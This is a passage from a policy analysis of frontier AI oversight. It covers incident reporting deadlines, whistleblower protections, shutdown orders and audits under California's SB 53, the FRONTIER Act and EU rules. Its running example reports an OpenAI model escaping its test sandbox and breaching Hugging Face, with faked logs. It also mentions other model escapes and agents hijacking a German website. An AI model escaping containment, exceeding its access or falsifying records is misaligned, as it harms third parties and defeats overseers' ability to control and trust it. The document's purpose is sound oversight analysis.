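When the deadline starts may matter more than how long it is. If OpenAI first connected its models to the breach on 21 July, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 24 July, three days after the company disclosed the breach publicly. But the FRONTIER Act's deadline starts when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May already amounted to a loss of control, the company would have owed a report weeks before anything reached Hugging Face. Whether it owed that report depends on what it knew in May, which the outside reviewers did not investigate.

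### What a report contains and who reads it

SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires very little information. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The FRONTIER Act requires much the same, and the Under Secretary may, but need not, require more by regulation.

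After the Hugging Face breach, people wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, when OpenAI detected the problem, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. A developer could leave all of this out of a Californian report and still comply. The EU's code calls for much more, including the chain of events, an analysis of the causes and any related near misses. Companies must update their report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final one within 60 days of resolving it. Arnold and Llerena similarly recommend a short notice first and a full account once the emergency is over, so that engineers can fix the problem before they write about it.

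California's emergency office must review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public. The office or the Attorney General may then forward a report to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Californians cannot obtain these reports through a public records request.

The only information certain to reach California's Legislature is an annual summary, with the incidents anonymised and aggregated. Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date and shows no filing yet. It will be hard to make the summary both anonymous and useful. If only one developer has had an incident, any detail will identify that developer to anyone who follows the news, but legislators can't act on a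 summary without detail.

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents. Large developers must also use it to send summaries of any assessments they make of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The volume of submissions is not public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

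In *Trust but Verify*, a report on how California should carry out the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say that how to sort incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They also conclude that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Congress would be in much the same position under the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary's first anonymised summary would be due by 1 January 2028. If the Under Secretary reviewed an incident a week after sending that summary, Congress might not hear about it through this channel until the following January. In Europe, Article 55 does not require the Commission to pass incident reports to the Parliament.

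### Why incidents go unreported

Older reporting systems in other industries show how many problems can go unreported. In 1986 Congress's audit office estimated that fewer than 1% of the problems hospitals had with medical devices were reported to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that serious problems were less likely to be reported than minor ones. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring reports of deaths and serious injuries from hospitals, which saw the harm and had no product to defend, as well as from manufacturers.

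Medical device manufacturers must now normally report within 30 days. They must include malfunctions that hurt no one if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart and colleagues, 2025) examined about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to the end of 2022. Nearly two-thirds concerned malfunctions, which a law limited to actual injuries would have missed. About 71% of the reports arrived on time, and 9% arrived more than six months after the company had learned of the event. Many of the rest had missing or invalid dates. So companies file many reports late even under an established duty backed by a large agency.

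Victims of cyberattacks also often fail to report them. In 2022, the FBI secretly gained access to the network of a ransomware gang called Hive and compared the gang's records with the complaints the FBI had received. Only about a fifth of the victims had gone to law enforcement. Such a comparison is rarely possible because it requires a list of incidents that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report them.

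No such list exists for frontier AI, but a few cases are public. The day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents of their own. The public learned from a Reuters report, not from OpenAI, that the company's agents had hijacked a German website in May. KQED points out that other developers' silence does not prove that their models have not escaped.

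Under the present rules, a company that reports a problem gets more scrutiny than one that doesn't. This may partly explain the request described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Requiring every developer to report would remove OpenAI's disadvantage, though the company may also have changed its mind about the risk.

Fines can make hiding an incident more expensive. In California, a large developer that fails to report one can owe up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act would apply to any developer of a frontier model and count each day as a separate violation, so hiding an incident for a year could cost $365 million. If the government caught and punished one concealment in twenty, the expected penalty for hiding an incident for a year would be about $18 million under the bill,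 compared with $50,000 in California.

A daily fine may discourage a company that has missed the deadline from reporting at all. A company already six months late would expose itself to roughly $180 million in penalties by reporting, so its lawyers may well advise against it. State attorneys general who had opted in to receive the reports could also sue. The bill gives broad immunity from lawsuits to the outside organisations that verify a developer's safety, but it doesn't protect developers that report promptly.

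### How aviation gets its reports

American aviation has dealt with this fear by waiving some penalties in exchange for information. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same high ground. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

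The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no power over them, took over the reports the next year. NASA removes the names before sharing anything. If a pilot files a report within ten days, the FAA will waive the fine or suspension for an inadvertent violation, as long as the pilot has no other violation in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents get no such protection. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have filed more than two million reports, and recently they have filed about 100,000 a year.

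These figures show that a confidential channel can collect far more near misses than an inspector ever could. They do not measure how often mistakes happen, because people choose whether to report.

The bargain would be harder to strike with AI developers. A pilot's licence matters a great deal to the pilot, and the FAA can promise to leave it alone. A $1 million fine matters little to OpenAI, which has more to fear from lawsuits and lost customers, so a promise to waive the fine would do little to encourage honest reporting. Limited protection from liability would be a stronger incentive, but it could make it harder for people the company had harmed to get compensation. A legislature could reasonably offer it for near misses and exclude incidents with victims. Or it could protect individual engineers, whose situation is much more like a pilot's than their employer's is.

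### Reading the reports and investigating

An incident report can arrive on time and still do no good if the people who could act on it cannot see it. For about twenty years the FDA let some manufacturers send summaries of certain device problems to a database hidden from the public. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had been reported to that database since 2016. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Surgeons who checked the public record would have thought the staplers much safer than they were. The FDA ended the programme and released the data in 2019.

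In 2009 the health department's inspector general found that the FDA did not consistently read new reports about medical devices promptly and rarely acted against companies that filed late. Officials who receive AI incident reports will probably have few enough to read them all, but they will struggle to understand a short statement from a company that knows far more than they do, and to find out what it left out.

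In aviation, a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. It decides for itself what to examine and can subpoena witnesses and documents. It cannot fine anyone, and courts cannot use its reports as evidence in suits for damages, which gives companies less reason to obstruct it. The Department of Transportation can reject the board's recommendations to it, but must reply to each one in writing within 90 days.

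OpenAI chose who would review the July incident and which dates and subjects they could examine. The review still produced important findings, including the faked logs, and OpenAI could have refused to have one. But the reviewers couldn't determine whether the company had ignored earlier warnings, which is probably what a legislator would ask first.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the incident, and his general powers allow him to demand records. Such an inquiry concerns possible violations of the law, so OpenAI has good reason to be guarded. SB 53 gives no investigative powers to the emergency office that receives the reports. Congress has created nothing like the transport board for AI, and a board that reviewed major cyberattacks without a statutory basis lasted only three years.

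Of the bodies that currently receive incident reports, the European Commission has the strongest legal powers. It can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. In August 2026, a few weeks after the breach, it gained the power to enforce these rules with fines. Legislators elsewhere could learn a lot from how it uses its powers in the next breach.

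The FRONTIER Act contains a partial substitute. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order one of the largest developers to undergo an extra assessment by an independent verification organisation, which would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The Under Secretary could then ask for the full report and the material behind it. This comes fairly close to an investigation, but it would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and only after the Under Secretary had licensed an organisation to do the work. For an incident at a smaller developer, the Under Secretary would have the developer's own report and no subpoena power to check it.

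### Ordering a developer to stop

None of the three state laws lets the office that receives an incident report shut down a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

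To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would then have to issue a final order with written findings before the provisional one expired. If the developer requested a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days, five days would remain. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. If the provisional order lapsed first, the Secretary could not issue another one on the same facts. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison.

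These limits protect developers from an open-ended shutdown based on a guess. They also require the Secretary to gather technical evidence quickly, but the bill provides few ways to get it. After the July breach, the Secretary would have needed to show a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The actual harm was far smaller, and OpenAI says it deactivated the research prototype. The strongest evidence of continuing danger would have been in the company's own records.

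A report may also never reach the Secretary. Developers would send incident reports to the Under Secretary, who would have to review them but would not have to pass them on. Only the verification organisations would have to alert the Secretary, within 72 hours of deciding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, however long that decision took. They would assess only the largest developers, so nobody would have to alert the Secretary to an equally dangerous model built by a smaller company.

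The Secretary would have to send a copy of any emergency order, with the reasons and any technical assessment, to the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers within three days. That is a far better alarm for legislators than an anonymised annual summary, but it would work only when the Secretary issued an order. If the Secretary received a serious referral and did nothing, the bill would not require anyone to tell Congress.

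Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that developers would have to build a way to shut their models down, and that the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Such incidents would include loss of control and unintended behaviour that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill would initially apply to companies that earn at least $500 million from the technology, and to models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop.

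Officials would find it much easier to show that a model has escaped than that it is about to cause a catastrophe, so the Kill Switch Act would be easier to use. The July incident would probably have qualified as a loss of control. But Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by the time OpenAI announced its role, so a shutdown order could only have prevented a later attack. The requirement to preserve records may be as useful for that as the power to order a shutdown, because investigators could examine the records.

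The two bills also conflict, because the FRONTIER Act would reserve such restrictions for the Secretary of Commerce unless another law expressly refers to its section on emergency orders. If Congress passed both bills without fixing this, a developer that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue in court that the wrong department had issued it. The government might answer that it was responding to a past incident, not a future risk. The model's status would be in doubt until a judge ruled.

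### Whether a self-report is a fire alarm

Fire alarms, as McCubbins and Schwartz used the term, depend on citizens and interest groups who are harmed by a violation, notice it, and have a reason to complain. A developer's report on itself is not a fire alarm in this sense, because an incident reporting law puts the duty to report on the company that caused the problem, which usually has a reason to say nothing. The two look alike to a legislature because both cost little and bring it information without inspectors. A self-report is more like a tax return, which people fill in more carefully when someone might check it.

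Hugging Face's disclosure, rather than OpenAI's, served as the fire alarm in July. Hugging Face had suffered the harm, found it at its own expense, and told both the police and the public. OpenAI's announcement identified the attacker, which Hugging Face could not do, but it came after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI's disclosure of the other escape a day earlier shows that a developer will sometimes report a problem without a public complaint from a victim, though the case of the German website shows that this does not always happen.

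Victims have a weak position under these laws. Hugging Face could have used California's portal as a member of the public, but the emergency office would not have had to read its report. Hugging Face would also have struggled to explain why the event qualified as a critical safety incident, since it did not know that a frontier model was involved, let alone whose. The FRONTIER Act also makes the review of public reports optional.

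Legislatures could bring self-reporting closer to a fire alarm at little expense by requiring the regulator to read credible reports from victims and ask developers whether their models were responsible. A developer that had kept quiet would then have to admit the incident or lie to an official, knowing that the victim had its own evidence. This would not help with an escape that stayed within a developer's network, because only the company's employees could raise an alarm.

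## Whistleblower channels

Employees can raise an alarm about an AI model before it has harmed anyone. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that twenty House Democrats recounted this exchange in a letter to OpenAI on 29 October, citing *The New York Times*. OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

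Employees know which warnings executives have rejected, and this knowledge helps a legislator judge whether the company will fix a problem voluntarily.

A whistleblower channel is a legal route for insiders to report problems. For the channel to work, the law has to cover both the person reporting and the subject of the report, name a recipient who can act on it, punish retaliation, and override contracts that require silence. Some laws also offer financial rewards.

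### Who can report, and about what

The whistleblower clauses in California's SB 53 are the only ones in force in the United States that were written for frontier AI. They protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may exclude contractors, as well as engineers who train models, even when these people have seen the same test results as the safety team.

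Covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the public, but only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises this limit as too narrow. An employee who expected a model to kill ten people would not qualify. Covered employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself. This may be more useful, because an employee who sees a large developer skip a test promised in its safety framework can report that without estimating how many people might die.

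Large developers must also let these employees report internally and anonymously, and must update them every month on the investigation. Officers and directors receive the reports each quarter, except any who are accused in them. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises the clauses overall but credits the secure internal channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights. Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

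The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill led by Senator Chuck Grassley (R-Iowa), would cover far more people. It would protect current and former employees and contractors at any company, whatever their job. They could report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, and "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI considers this last category the bill's most important feature because it covers dangers even when no law is broken.

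However, the wording requires an employee to reasonably believe both that a danger exists and that the company has failed to respond properly. Someone who wants to alert the government before executives have decided what to do may not qualify. AIWI and CARMA's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes deleting the phrase for this reason among others. The two OpenAI employees would have been in a stronger position because their executives had already answered them.

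In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The same month, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan included a whistleblower title in their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The title covers the same people as Grassley's bill but defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law. It also refers to the statute protecting federal employees, which does cover substantial and specific dangers. A court might or might not read that reference as extending the protection to private employees.

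The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced seven weeks later, left out the whole title. It would let any member of the public report an incident to the Under Secretary, so an employee could do so, but the company could then fire the employee without violating the act. Preemption could also weaken California's protection. SB 53's whistleblower clauses are in the state's Labor Code and might survive, but if federal law displaced the law's disclosure and incident reporting duties, employees would have fewer violations to report.

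Whistleblower protection has many supporters but is easy to drop in a negotiation. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI and other organisations said that "multiple whistleblower accounts" called for a strong response (ARI, 2026). But whistleblower protections were not among the safeguards they listed as the minimum for a federal law.

The European Union relies on its general whistleblower directive of 2019. Since August 2026 the directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, including contractors, job applicants, former staff and colleagues who help with a report. It covers breaches of EU law and conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules, so some dangerous but lawful conduct falls outside it. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online channel that accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions. An engineer in San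 Francisco could also use the channel, but European national laws enforce the protection from retaliation, so that protection would probably be little help against an American employer.

Some general state whistleblower laws cover more than the new AI laws do. New York's labour law protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the employer has broken a law. Illinois widened its whistleblower law in a similar way in 2025. Legislators drafting AI clauses could copy these laws and avoid California's narrow definition of a covered employee.

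### Going directly to the legislature

Both the Grassley bill and the June draft would protect an employee who takes information to any member or committee of Congress. This would help if the regulator had become too lenient, because an official who ignores a report has little reason to tell Congress about it. Neither text mentions state legislators.

SB 53 protects reports to the state Attorney General, a "federal authority", or certain people within the company. It doesn't name the Legislature or define a federal authority, so a court would have to decide whether a member of Congress counts. As with incident reports, officials may forward an employee's report to the Legislature, but they only have to send the Legislature an anonymised annual summary. California's older whistleblower law also protects employees who testify at a public body's inquiry about a suspected violation. A state legislative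 committee could therefore give employees a protected way to testify by holding a hearing, but only about evidence that somebody has broken the law.

The EU directive treats telling an elected official much like telling the press. It normally protects workers who do so only if the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report, the public faces imminent danger, or there is a risk that the authorities will not handle a report properly. New York's law, by contrast, explicitly protects disclosures to Congress, the state legislature, and their members and employees, although workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer first.

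| Law or proposal | People protected | Dangers that break no law | Directly to legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks only | Not named |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, if the company failed to respond properly | Yes, Congress |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Current and former employees and contractors | Unclear | Yes, Congress |
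| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Nobody | No protection | No protection |
| European Union: directive and AI Act | Workers, contractors, applicants and helpers | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of EU rules | Under the conditions for public disclosure |
| New York: general labour law | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes | Yes, state legislature and Congress |

A legislator's staff lack the expertise to assess technical evidence, and they work for a politician who may want publicity. The House has an office that advises members on handling whistleblowers, which could help with confidentiality but not with assessing the evidence. An employee will often do better to go to a competent regulator first, and to Congress if the regulator does nothing.

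### What speaking up costs

The best-known evidence on employees as alarms comes from financial fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases that companies did not reveal themselves, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The study covered only detected frauds, so it cannot show how often employees knew of a fraud and stayed silent.

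In 82% of the cases where the whistleblowing employee's name was public, the employee reported being fired, resigning under pressure, or losing responsibilities. Dyck and colleagues were more surprised that any employees spoke up than that most did not.

Employees of AI companies have also had to choose between money and the freedom to speak. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million of vested shares when he left without signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws were little use because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

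Legislatures can make such promises unenforceable. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to prevent the disclosures it protects, and the Grassley bill would prevent any contract, including a compulsory arbitration agreement, from waiving the rights it grants. Financial regulation shows that these rules need enforcement. The SEC prohibits companies from impeding people who want to contact it, and in January 2024 it fined J.P. Morgan's brokerage business $18 million for having clients sign agreements that discouraged them from contacting the agency.

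Retaliation is harder to prove than a bad contract. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies the accusation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and other employees may decide for themselves why she was fired.

The same uncertainty surrounds the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired by early October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information, and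 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes it as calling the matter a "breach of trust". The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. They also warned of a "chilling" effect on colleagues, according to *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026).

Stronger protection from retaliation might not have helped them. Neither SB 53 nor the two federal proposals list an outside research group as a protected recipient, even one the company has hired to investigate. Reporting to someone who is not on such a list can leave an employee unprotected. In 2018, the Supreme Court held that Paul Somers could not use the anti-retaliation clause in the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform law because he had complained to his managers but not to the SEC before losing his job. Legislatures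 could add approved safety researchers to their lists of protected recipients and set rules on what employees may show them.

SB 53 and the Grassley bill make retaliation easier to prove. The employee has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, has the same rule, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that whistleblowers under that law need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

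Employees can still lose under a favourable rule. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined more than 700 decisions from Sarbanes-Oxley's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the Labor Department's first stage and 6.5% of those later heard by an administrative judge. Some complaints were surely weak, but Moberly also found that officials had read the law narrowly. Under the Grassley bill, AI employees would file complaints with the same department, but could go to court if it took more than 180 days. Successful employees would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay, and legal costs.

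### A warning without a channel

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher and took his concerns directly to the public, writing on social media that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as promotion for the company.

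*Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from Senator Ruben Gallego's office, cites the resignation as a reason to create a new committee with subpoena power. But Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was worried about what competition would lead companies to do later. His warning therefore gave legislators a reason to ask questions, but did not identify a model to examine or a decision to reverse.

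The warnings from the two OpenAI employees were less dramatic but would have been easier to act on. They concerned particular models and a gap in monitoring, which an inspector could have checked. A public post reaches legislators quickly and needs no statute, but an employee can't safely use one to describe a specific weakness, because attackers would learn about it too.

### Rewards and weak tips

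None of the AI laws or proposals in the table pays whistleblowers, but American law on fraud against the government lets successful whistleblowers keep a share of what the government recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government buys a great deal and these rewards are common, compared with 14% in other industries. The average reward in their successful cases was $46.7 million. Other differences between health care and the rest of the industries may explain part of the gap.

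It is unclear how whistleblower awards would work for AI. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. If California paid 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation, the employee would receive $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo had at stake. If the reported danger broke no law, there would be no fine to share. A legislature could instead pay awards from a fund financed by fees on large developers, but someone would have to decide how much to pay for a warning about a disaster that never happened.

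Rewards also attract people with nothing useful to report. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received 24,980 tips and awarded about $255 million to 47 people. Roughly 14,000 of the tips came from two people. At an hour per tip, reading those 14,000 would have occupied seven full-time staff for a year. The SEC requires people who want a reward for an anonymous tip to file through a lawyer, who has little reason to spend time on a hopeless case.

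The evidence so far suggests that larger rewards don't necessarily lower the quality of tips. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines court rulings that strengthened the financial incentives for reporting fraud against the government. After the rulings, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits and the government joined a larger share of them. An AI office would also receive tips from a much smaller industry, so it is more likely to struggle with one complicated tip that no one on its staff can evaluate than with thousands of frivolous ones.

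Tips also seem to change what companies do. Jaron Wilde (2017) compared companies named in whistleblowers' retaliation complaints to the Labor Department with similar companies that had no whistleblowers. Accounting irregularities and aggressive tax avoidance became less likely at the companies with whistleblowers, and the difference lasted at least two years. Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) found that the government started enforcement proceedings sooner and obtained larger penalties when a whistleblower was involved. Whistleblowers may come forward in the clearest cases, which would explain part of that result. The effect on AI developers could be weaker, because investigators can check accounts against common rules, while experts still disagree about how to test a frontier model.

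### When protection weakens managers

Protecting whistleblowers can also lead to worse work. The political scientist Michael Ting modelled this in *Whistleblowing* (2008), in which a politician relies on a manager, who in turn supervises an employee. The employee can go over the manager's head and tell the politician about a bad project. Protection makes this safer, so the politician may get more information. But it also makes the manager less able to punish poor work, because a lazy or careless employee can claim that any punishment is retaliation.

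A simplified version of the trade-off shows when protection is worthwhile. Let *c* be the chance that managers conceal a serious danger in a given year, *r* the increase in the chance that an employee reports it, and *V* the harm that a report would prevent. Protection is worth having if

*c* × *r* × *V* > the yearly cost of weaker discipline.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of managers concealing a danger in a given year, *c*, is 2%, that protection raises the chance of a report from 10% to 40%, and that a report would prevent $1 billion of harm. Protection then prevents an average of $6 million of harm a year, and is worth having if weaker discipline does less harm than that. If managers shared the legislature's aims and concealed a danger only once in 500 years, the benefit would fall to $600,000 a year. The harm from weaker discipline can include reduced safety as well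 as lost money, since a developer that hesitates to dismiss a careless tester may miss a dangerous result.

Supporters of whistleblower protections usually reply that a well-written law leaves managers most of their authority. Under SB 53, a developer can still dismiss a covered employee if it can prove it had independent reasons. This favours companies that keep good records of poor work, which competent managers do anyway. Employees must also reasonably believe what they report, so the law does not protect invented complaints.

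Reports can also help managers. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million reports that employees of American public companies had made through internal hotlines. Companies whose staff used the hotlines more, by a typical margin, later faced 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years. The reports did not necessarily cause the improvement, because staff at better-run companies may be more likely to trust the hotline. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that frequent complaints mean managers are losing control.

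Ting's concern is most serious where managers already want what legislators want. Managers at a frontier developer racing its competitors have very different goals from legislators, and the reply the OpenAI executives gave their staff suggests why. Limiting protection to a few safety specialists, as California does, reduces the harm from weaker discipline, but it also excludes most of the people who might notice a problem.

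### Secrets and small teams

AI employees handle information that could do damage if it spread, such as model weights and unpatched security flaws. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who discloses them to report a danger that breaks no law does not get this immunity. The Grassley bill would not clearly fill this gap, because it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and a developer could argue that revealing its trade secrets was unlawful. Congress could extend the 2016 immunity to the dangers the bill covers and give the regulator a secure system for receiving technical evidence.

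Small teams make anonymity difficult. If only five people saw a test result, the company can easily guess who reported it. A report is also less likely when fewer people know. Suppose each person who knows about a danger has a 5% chance of speaking up, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, where *n* is the number who know. That is 92% for 50 people and 23% for five. For an even chance of a report, five people would each need about a 13% chance of speaking up.

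Colleagues influence one another's willingness to speak out. Seeing someone fired may silence the rest of a team, while joining a large group makes each member harder to punish. *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026) reports that a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a public letter in July. But a letter with that many signatories will rarely reveal a secret known to only a few of them.

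Developers can make these teams smaller by restricting access to test results, often for good security reasons. A legislature could require them to show serious results to a minimum number of staff outside the team that built the model, all of whom would have whistleblower protection. More people would then know about a danger, and the company would find it harder to identify who reported it.

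## Standing technical audits and government testing

In a standing technical audit, an outside body examines a developer's models and safety practices on a schedule, whether or not anyone has complained. This matters when only a few people know about a danger, because they may not report it even if the law protects them. Audits are the main form of police patrol oversight in the frontier AI laws, although private firms carry them out and the developer pays for them.

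Illinois's SB 315 is the only American law that requires standing technical audits of frontier AI developers. Advocates had wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, neither state's law kept it. Virginia has ordered officials to study whether independent verification organisations (IVOs) would work there, according to DLA Piper (2026). The White House's SI Force has set a deadline for hiring auditors that is a year earlier than Illinois's.

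### Following a framework and having a good one

Suppose a developer commits in its safety framework to asking every new model 200 questions about biological weapons before release. A compliance audit would check whether staff asked the questions, recorded the answers and responded to them as the framework requires. A developer can pass such an audit even if its framework requires very little. An adequacy audit would also check whether 200 questions are enough, and whether a determined user could still get dangerous help from a model that passed.

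Illinois's SB 315 requires only a compliance audit. Large developers must describe how they approach ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and the internal use of models. The statute sets no minimum standard for any of them. An auditor can therefore report that a developer skipped a topic or broke a promise, but has no statutory basis for reporting that a promise was too weak.

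OpenAI proposed a similar audit in a June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that this audit would test whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether its public reports were complete or its redactions justified.

The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of audit, depending on the developer's size. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The bill sets minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not adopt an empty one. Very large developers would also need regular assessments by a licensed IVO, which would judge whether the framework and the company's safety practices were adequate.

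| | Illinois: SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Main question | Did the developer follow the rules on frameworks and disclosure? | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are the framework and safety practices adequate? |
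| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer, from a licensed pool |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| What the regulator receives | Redacted report | Redacted report, and possibly the full one | Full report |

A well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything would escape all three audits, because each depends partly on revenue.

An IVO would have to decide whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines these as levels at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. If *B* is the expected value of the benefits, *p* the chance of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause, the developer passes when

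*B* > *p* × *L*.

Suppose a model's benefits are worth $40 billion and the catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. The IVO could then accept any chance of catastrophe below 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show how permissive the test could be. By comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the yearly chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000. The test would also allow more danger from a more profitable model, even if the people at risk received none of the benefits. Nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe precisely, so the result would depend heavily on the IVO's judgement, and therefore on who chose the IVO.

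### Who picks the auditor and who pays

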